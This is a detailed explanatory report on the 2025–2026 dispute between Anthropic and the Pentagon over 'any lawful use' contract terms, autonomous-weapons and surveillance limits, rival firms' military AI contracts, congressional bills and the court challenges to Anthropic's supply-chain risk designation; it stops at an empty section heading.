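The talks began over adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on using Claude for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the Washington appeal. The clause would also have covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. Anthropic says that officials had not objected to its restrictions when they began using Claude Gov in March 2025.

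Michael had taken over the Pentagon's AI work in August. He told Pirate Wires, an American technology publication, that he read the existing contracts and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do". One of those things was using Claude to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force). He blamed the Biden officials who had signed the first deals. That was only partly fair, because the Pentagon signed its $200 million agreement with Anthropic six months after Biden left office. But his complaint was reasonable. Planning strikes is ordinary staff work in any army, and a military that had bought AI to help with its work was unlikely to accept that ban for long.

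The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave way on most of the list and kept only its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February, Amodei wrote that national security agencies were already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations.

### The emails and the missile question

The emails began on 4 December, around the time of an exchange that soured the talks. Michael asked Amodei to imagine that hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and that Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). In a later court declaration, Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception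 to one of the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a nuclear strike, probably the same exchange. Anthropic denied the remark about calling and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

Both sides may have remembered the conversation honestly. Anthropic could have meant the phone call as a concession, a way around its own rule in an emergency, while Michael could have taken it to mean that he would need a company's permission while missiles were in the air. No commander could wait for that call. A written exception for missile defence was the sensible remedy, and Anthropic says it was willing to give one.

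Amodei then fell ill, and the talks stalled over the holidays. On 9 January Hegseth issued his AI strategy memorandum, which had a subsection titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also said publicly that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". After that, Michael could not accept even a narrow exception without departing from his superior's order. But he kept trading drafts with Amodei, so he presumably thought some wording could satisfy both Hegseth and Amodei.

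Michael wrote to Amodei on 14 January to restart the talks. Amodei replied the next day with a long explanation of the limits he proposed. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

The two sides were less polite in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI within democracies, and gave an interview on the same subject to the New York Times on 12 February. On 15 February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior administration official saying the Pentagon was considering ending its relationship with Anthropic. At 10:27 that night, Amodei wrote to Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal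 language", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

The Pentagon was asking four companies for the same terms. Fortune (2026) reported on 21 February that only xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" and that the others still had restrictions. Three days later, a researcher named Daniels told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Meta, Google and xAI had all been willing to comply, which limited Anthropic's bargaining power. Anthropic looks less isolated in Fortune's account than in Daniels's.

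### The reported use of Claude in Venezuela

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Press reports in February said the military had used Claude in the operation through Palantir software. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account from November, repeats the claim from Al Jazeera. Anthropic would not discuss individual operations, and no public account explains Claude's role, which could have ranged from summarising intercepted messages to helping plan the raid.

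The operation probably also prompted one of the Pentagon's complaints. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the military's use of their technology during active operations. He later explained that he was referring to a comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. The court named neither the vendor nor the operation, but press accounts suggest they were Palantir and the Maduro raid. The government's evidence did not establish whether the executive doubted the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the military's use of the technology, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

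Michael worried about dependence. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), he described how defence leaders realised that they could not easily do without Claude and might lose it. That worry was sound even if the executive's question was innocent, because an army should not rely on a single supplier for anything important. But Michael's memorandum also called the use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. If so, the military could use Claude in a raid to seize a foreign head of state without breaching either limit Anthropic was defending.

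### Fully autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023, sorts weapons by what the human operator does. Anthropic's limit would have applied to Claude roughly as follows:

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Example | Use of Claude under Anthropic's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Chooses the target | A "fire and forget" missile | Allowed |
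| Human-supervised | Watches and can stop an attack | A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Probably allowed |
| Fully autonomous | Activates the weapon | A drone that finds and attacks radars by itself | Forbidden |

The directive does not ban the third type. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. A commander who decides when and where to release a weapon may satisfy the rule without approving each shot. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before development, and three must approve them again before use. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who approve development. The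 deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

Amodei argued that language models make mistakes, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that an error might kill American soldiers or civilians. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle, and in his statement of 26 February he accepted that they might prove critical to national defence. He also said that the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. By Amodei's reasoning, the limit should lapse once the models are reliable enough.

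The Pentagon's answer is that reliability in war is a military judgement. Officers routinely decide whether an imperfect weapon is better than the alternative, and unlike the supplier, they know the enemy, the terrain and the risks of doing nothing. Michael said the military was developing procedures that would allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he traced the dispute to a debate about Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put weapons in space. This is his best example, because an interceptor that hits a missile in space is unlikely to kill a bystander and may have to fire before anyone has time to think. But it is a poor argument for a clause covering every sort of target, particularly if Anthropic had already agreed to missile defence.

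The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions, and Fortune suggested that the two sides might be defining "autonomous" differently. If the Pentagon meant what it said, Anthropic's limit would not have restricted its plans for the time being. Officials could reply that even an unneeded clause gives a supplier grounds for a dispute later. Anthropic could reply that the directive is only the department's own policy. Hegseth can rewrite it as long as he tells the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, and an "any lawful use" clause would then allow whatever the new version allowed. Anthropic has the stronger argument, because a buyer's present intentions offer weak protection when the contract lets the buyer change its mind.

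The limit on fully autonomous weapons was also narrower than many of its supporters thought. According to GZERO Media (2026), language models let the American military process five times as many targets a day through Maven, its targeting system. Unless the number of reviewers also rises fivefold, each reviewer has less time per target, and the limit does not prevent hurried approvals. In June 2026 an interviewer asked Amodei about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International said had killed 156 people. He said he did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with it, but that such use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits.

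### Mass surveillance of Americans

Anthropic's case on surveillance depended much less on how well Claude worked. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". American agencies can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations from data brokers without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and until recently nobody had the staff to combine them all.

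Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million phones. If an analyst needed ten minutes to work out where each owner lives, works, worships and sees a doctor, the job would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Many copies of a language model could finish it in days. The agency would break no law by doing this, just as it broke none by buying the data. Anthropic also made a smaller point about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

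The Pentagon replied that the law already governs surveillance. The Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the department's own intelligence rules restrict what it may collect on Americans, and it said it had no plans for mass surveillance. Congress can also change the law if it objects to the trade in personal data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate did not pass it. A supplier that imposes a similar rule by contract is giving itself a power that Congress chose not to use. Analyzing bulk data also has legitimate defensive uses, such as finding foreign agents who approach soldiers online.

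The Pentagon's reply that it will follow the law does not quite answer Amodei's objection that the law permits too much. But his objection doesn't show that an AI company is the right body to fill the gap. The best defence of Anthropic is that it was only declining to do a particular kind of work itself, and the Pentagon remained free to do that work with another company's model or with its own analysts.

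The word "mass" was also a problem. A contract has to cover the cases between a search for 50 named suspects, which is plainly not mass surveillance, and a search of the whole population, which plainly is. Anthropic's draft apparently tried to do so by prohibiting "analysis of bulk acquired data". According to Parameter, a financial news site summarising other press reports, the agreement fell through when officials demanded that Anthropic delete that phrase. Parameter is a weak source, but its account fits Michael's complaint, quoted by SecurityWeek, that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people using their AI system". Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account and says the protections it wanted were narrow. Still, the opposing sides describe the same sticking point, so they are probably right about it.

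### Elected officials and the supplier's right to refuse

According to Fortune, Michael said that a company supplying the Pentagon must let it do "Department of War things". The serious argument for this principle is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question his defence secretary, but neither chose Amodei. Missile makers don't choose targets. If each AI supplier attached its own moral conditions, commanders would have to check every plan against several companies' rules, which executives could change, and in wartime this could lead to deaths.

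Wei and Shu (2026) state this worry more precisely in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep control of matters such as which model handles a task, when it changes version, what it refuses and who approves the final action. A supplier can erode that control without ill will, for example by training a new version to refuse more requests, or just by being able to withdraw once the army has built its routines around one product. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that Anthropic did any of this. It recommends keeping the rules and approvals in software that the state owns, and making the models inside that software easy to replace. An army that did this could accept a supplier's usage restrictions, because it could send the forbidden tasks to another model.

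Anthropic holds that a seller may decline a deal, and it told the Washington court that if the two sides could not agree on how to work together, they should not work together. Amodei offered more than once to help move the Pentagon to another vendor. He said that the company had never objected to a particular operation and that he knew of no case in which its restrictions had obstructed one. On this view, a limit the buyer knows about in advance is very different from a veto over an operation, because the buyer can plan around the limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael had charged that it had, but his only support was the offer to grant exceptions by phone.

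The weak point in Anthropic's position is that the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier meant less when Anthropic's product was already running on classified networks and would take months to replace. This gave Anthropic power even if it never mentioned it. But Anthropic did not use that power to demand new terms. The Pentagon wanted to change the contract, and Anthropic was willing to continue on looser terms than the existing ones.

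The two principles conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Hegseth could have made "any lawful use" a condition of purchase while accepting Anthropic's right to refuse the deal. The principles conflict only if the government takes the product on its own terms or punishes the company for refusing to sell it that way, and Hegseth threatened both at the end of February.

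### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable" and said he would love to work with the company. He never suggested that Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei thought the two threats contradicted each other, and the court later agreed.

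The $200 million contract, spread over two years, was worth $100 million a year to Anthropic, only about 0.7 percent of the $14 billion in annual revenue that Parameter says the company was then projecting. The threat to cut Anthropic off from everyone affiliated with the Pentagon was far more serious, because that group includes many of the largest companies in the country.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He described the disputed uses as a "narrow set of cases" and offered no new compromise. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Those terms bound the Pentagon only as any contract binds a party that agrees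 to it. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation just over an hour after Trump's post and called the decision final.

Michael and Amodei kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick draft, wrote "I think we are very close here" and added that he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letters. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed they had been very close to a deal. They may have been too optimistic, since Hegseth still insisted on "all lawful uses" and Michael would have needed his approval for any deal.

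### Michael's later account of the terms

On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still a supply-chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms forbade using its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and that a supplier with such terms was useless to a department whose other suppliers develop weapons.

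This doesn't match the court's finding that Anthropic held on to only two limits in the negotiation. As long as people choose the targets, neither limit covers battlefield management, which means using software to track forces and coordinate their actions. The Pentagon was using Claude in Maven, which does something very similar, and CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models to support the war in Iran after the talks collapsed.

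Michael may have been describing the 25 pages he read in August 2025, which went well beyond the final two limits. He may also have been thinking of contractors. Anthropic's general usage policy has long forbidden customers to design weapons, so an arms manufacturer that bought the ordinary commercial version of Claude could have run into that ban. Either way, he gave viewers a reason for the designation that Anthropic had largely offered to remove before Hegseth made it.

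### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The policy, first published in 2023, explains how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards did not keep pace with their abilities, but the new version dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, the company promised to publish safety goals, which it calls Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

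Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and that one company could not meet some of the requirements for stronger models on its own. It also cited a political climate that had turned against regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

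No source shows that the Pentagon asked for this change. CNN, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reported that it was unrelated to the talks. Hegseth's demand on 24 February concerned only what customers could do with Claude, while the scaling policy governs what Anthropic does with its own models. A rewrite of that size must also have begun well before the ultimatum, though perhaps not before the talks. Competition explains the change better than pressure from Hegseth. The US government may still have had some indirect influence. A pledge to pause is easier to keep when a company expects regulators to hold its rivals to the same rule, and by 2026 the government had made clear that it would not do that.

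## February to summer 2026: other companies sign Pentagon contracts

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon about five hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) reported it at 10:12 p.m. Washington time on 27 February. Sam Altman wrote that two of his company's most important safety principles were a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon "agrees with these principles". Anthropic had just lost its contract over nearly the same limits. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.

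### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may use its models "for all lawful purposes", which is in substance the clause Anthropic had refused. Four limits follow:

- The system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
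- It will not take other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same authorities.
- Nobody may use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the Fourth Amendment, FISA and several other laws and rules.
- It may do domestic police work only as far as the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the army's role in law enforcement, and other laws permit.

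OpenAI summarised its position as three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The summary is much firmer than the contract because the red lines have no conditions, while every limit in the contract's published wording depends on what existing law or policy requires.

The weapons limit depends on whether policy "requires human control". *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten blog analysis written with advice from a national security lawyer, found no rule specific to autonomous weapons except the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to control each attack. An official could reasonably conclude that policy seldom requires human control, in which case the limit would seldom apply.

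In response to concerns that the government might loosen its rules, OpenAI said later changes would make no difference because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argued that the contract does not fix the rules in this way. The published text supports their view. It gives a date for only one rule, the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, in a sentence about testing weapons. The sentence about human control refers to law and policy without a date, and lawyers would normally read that as the law and policy in force when somebody uses the system.

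OpenAI had a better argument about enforcement. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other protections around a model), and have cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". It said this would let it verify independently that nobody crossed the red lines. Anthropic could do none of this with Claude Gov, whose filter produced scores that the company never saw. An operator who sees all the requests might also notice many small lookups adding up to a surveillance programme. On enforcement, OpenAI's claim to have more guardrails than Anthropic may well be right.

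The cloud condition restricts autonomous weapons less than OpenAI suggested. It rules out some fully autonomous weapons, because a drone that loses its radio link needs a model on board. But Maven already sends approved targets to weapon systems over a network, and a model in a data centre could in principle approve the targets.

Outsiders can't check the enforcement terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) drew on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. A legible clause allows OpenAI engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run military operations. The engineers are there to help officials install and use the system, so it is unclear how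 far they could also police its use.

The same lawsuit also produced a version of the contract that described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said this was a Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract did not include it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

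The denials are specific and probably true, but both come from parties to the contract, and the government has blacked out the text under the same heading in the 27 February version. The request was not outlandish, since Anthropic had advertised in 2025 that Claude Gov would "refuse less" on classified material. An outsider would need to know how much less, and on which subjects.

### The amendments of 2 March

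OpenAI's wording drew immediate criticism, including from customers. The Decoder reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store. Altman, who later called the deal "definitely rushed", went back to Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI published two additional sentences.

The first provision, "consistent with applicable laws", prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon says it understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

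This was a real concession, because Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over bought data, and the Pentagon now accepted wording about it within four days. Perhaps the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" made the wording acceptable, or perhaps the Pentagon could not risk losing a second supplier in a week. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides had agreed on the language but not yet formally signed it. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, but the final text is still not public.

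### xAI and Google

xAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes" before the Anthropic deadline. A deal to use its Grok models on classified systems became public on 23 February, the day before Hegseth met Amodei, so Hegseth already had a replacement of sorts when he delivered his ultimatum. The contract's wording is not public. In July Senator Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, was still asking the Pentagon how xAI's terms differed from those of the other companies.

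Google followed in the last week of April, amending its existing contract to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology news site, obtained the main terms from an unnamed source, and other outlets repeated them. Under the wording given in Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly has no veto over lawful uses. It also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), whereas OpenAI kept control of its own.

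Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised his employer for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". According to PYMNTS, a company spokesperson told Reuters that giving officials access to Google's commercial models, on industry-standard terms and partly on Google's own infrastructure, was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

Google did turn down one military project that year. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. A company can decline a project without anyone else's agreement or any monitoring. But declining only controls what its own engineers build, and the Pentagon can still use Gemini for a similar task.

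### The eight agreements of 1 May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Reflection and, a few hours later, Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the permitted use as "lawful operational use" on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle Secret and more highly classified information. The announcement mentions no limit on surveillance or weapons. Several of the eight companies mainly supply chips and computing, so usage restrictions may have mattered less to them than to model developers. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet publicly released a model.

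The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", and its trouble replacing Claude shows why. Warren suspected a further motive, citing a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give up its objections. The Pentagon could have had both motives, since signing more suppliers also weakens the bargaining position of one that is holding out. Warren asked for the full terms of all eight contracts and asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the companies narrower language than it had offered Anthropic.

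The contracts cover more than software. The classified deals build on agreements from July 2025, in which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI promised to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, take part in simulated scenarios and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that a company forecasting the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest. Her objection is sensible, but so is the Pentagon's request, because only the developers have seen their next models.

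### A ban, and a ban that follows the law

If a contract forbids a use outright, the ban applies even if the use is legal or later becomes legal. Forbidding the use only "where the law forbids it" adds very little to an "any lawful use" clause, which already excludes illegal uses. The narrower ban does make an illegal use a breach of contract, so the company may terminate, as OpenAI said it could.

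An outright ban on "mass" surveillance also has drawbacks, because the two sides have to agree on what counts as "mass." Lawyers have argued over the meaning of the Fourth Amendment for two centuries and have a large body of rulings to go by, so a government lawyer has a respectable reason to prefer wording that tracks the law.

| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who controls the safety settings |
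|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (proposed, refused) | No mass surveillance, lawful or not | No fully autonomous lethal use, lawful or not | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it after delivery |
| OpenAI, 28 February | No "unconstrained monitoring", as the law defines it | Barred where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, 2 March | No intentional surveillance, including with bought data | Unchanged | OpenAI |
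| Google (as reported) | Should not serve mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | The same condition | Google, at the government's request |
| xAI | No limit made public | No limit made public | Not public |
| The other companies of 1 May | No limit made public | No limit made public | Not public |

Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone-location records for an American city, which agencies can do without a warrant, and uses a model to work out where each phone's owner lives, works and worships.

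Anthropic's proposal would have stopped this. The office is examining a whole population, and the draft reportedly named "analysis of bulk acquired data".

OpenAI's original wording probably would not have stopped an office from monitoring people with records it had bought. The office would argue that records anyone can buy are not "private information", that its internal rules constrain the monitoring, and that the work is consistent with the listed authorities because none of them forbids it.

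The most natural reading of the March wording forbids the analysis, since the office is deliberately tracking Americans with commercially acquired information. But a request for only the phones that had also been in Tehran might pass, because the office could say that it was looking for foreign agents and processed everyone else's records incidentally. It might also argue that device numbers without names are not "identifiable", though that is hard to maintain when it works out where the owners sleep. The government could also read the phrase "consistent with applicable laws" as limiting the whole ban to unlawful surveillance. Courts try to avoid readings like that, because the sentence about bought data would then have almost no purpose, but nobody can be confident how a judge would decide.

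Under Google's reported terms, the office could probably go ahead with the analysis if an analyst supervised it, provided the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. Google's public statement is ambiguous in the same way. Nothing public in the terms of xAI or the other companies would prevent the analysis.

These answers depend on somebody noticing. On the published evidence, only OpenAI has a way to find out for itself, and the government has blacked out the section that might describe it. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren asked whether the Pentagon buys bulk location data and uses AI to analyse it.

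### What the staff did, and what it changed

In late February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their companies to refuse the same uses as Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned in early March. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than the company gave them.

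On 13 March employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, took the unusual step of filing a brief in support of their employers' competitor, Anthropic, in its Washington appeal, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and the main technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and ruled against Anthropic in September.

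Google's staff tried again on 27 April, when more than 560 of them published a letter urging chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. News of Google's classified deal with the Pentagon broke within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google had apparently signed the amendment that same Monday, so the letter came too late to influence it. The company then told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

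Pressure therefore changed only OpenAI's contract, and the employees were only partly responsible. Users were also leaving for Claude that weekend, and lawyers were publicly criticizing the contract's wording. Google's employees won no changes. In 2018, more than 3,000 of them had signed the letter against Project Maven, and Google let that contract lapse. Fortune (2026) pointed to another difference from 2018. Google could now say that its competitors had accepted the same terms and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. The government's treatment of Anthropic had made those risks easy to describe, and an executive who wanted to refuse in April 2026 had to explain to shareholders why the company should risk the same treatment.

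### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The draft clause that GSA released on 6 March would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The licence would have lasted only for the term of the contract, but a company could not have withdrawn it from an agency that broke the company's usage policy. OpenAI relies on that remedy in its Pentagon deal. The law firm Venable (2026) noted that the government could also have integrated the system with its own systems for any lawful purpose.

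Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, explained that the draft barred refusals under company policy but did not require a company to retrain its model. A company could apparently have kept a refusal learned in training but would have had to remove a filter enforcing the same rule. This is odd, since both may come from the same company policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the licence on 2 April. Contractors also objected, particularly those whose commercial products have built-in safety filters. GSA removed both provisions from its June redraft. According to Pullin and colleagues, the new licence covered only the purposes defined in each contract and the features a supplier sells commercially. Industry filed more comments by early August, before GSA issued the final clause that Mondaq reported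 on.

After GSA's retreat from its March terms, a civilian agency can still write a broad purpose into an individual contract, but the supplier can negotiate or decline. Civilian agencies buy standard commercial products from many firms, most of which would have found the March terms unworkable. GSA also had to publish its draft and read the comments, whereas Hegseth imposed his "any lawful use" rule on the Pentagon through an internal memorandum, without asking contractors for comments.

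### Bills in Congress

If the contracts follow the law, Congress can tighten them all at once by changing it. Several Democrats introduced bills in spring 2026. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that on 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy, and included much of a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, two senior Democrats. The Republican majority accepted the text.

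The draft would write the Pentagon directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, specify what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would need a fail-safe for manual control and records of how it selected targets. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would also have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

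This falls short of Anthropic's limit, because a weapon that attacks by itself would be legal as long as a person could intervene. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous systems. The draft would still strengthen OpenAI's contract considerably, because the words "where law requires human control" would then refer to a specific statute, which Hegseth could not rewrite as he could a directive.

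The committee's text is weaker on surveillance, with less specific protections than the other Democratic proposals. An amendment that Representative Valerie Foushee drafted for the House bill, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), lists domestic surveillance among the risks of military AI, but only surveillance that "implicate[s] the Fourth Amendment or applicable Federal privacy law". The office with the location records would say that its work implicates neither. The gap in the law that Amodei described therefore largely remains.

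None of this is law yet. In July the House narrowly passed its version of the defence bill, and Senate Democrats blocked theirs in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. In mid-November Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with the two chambers still to negotiate a final version. Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the committee that adopted his text. He could bring it back in 2027, but it would still need the signature of the president, who ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

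## March to November 2026: two courts judge the blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March 2026, five days after it received Hegseth's letters. Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee, heard one in the federal district court in San Francisco. The other went straight to the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (D.C. Circuit). The 2018 law behind Section 4713 lets an excluded supplier petition that court within 60 days of the notice, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it two to one.

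### Four measures, and whom each one bound

The government took four measures against Anthropic between 27 February and 3 March. Lin ruled on the first three in this table, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the last.

| Measure | Whom it bound | What it required | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users | Lin barred the agencies from carrying it out |
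| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every company that does business with the US military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation, 3 March | Pentagon buyers of national security systems, and their contractors on those systems | Keep Anthropic out as a supplier or subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Section 4713 designation, 3 March | The Pentagon, and contractors whom its contracting officers instruct | Remove Claude from the Pentagon's information systems | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

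The two social media posts were much broader than the two formal designations. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer used Claude to answer its employees' questions about holiday pay. Hegseth's post required the manufacturer to drop Claude. The Section 3252 designation did not, because it covered only national security systems, and the Pentagon's rules exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. The Section 4713 designation did not require it either, at least by itself. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

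### The March injunction

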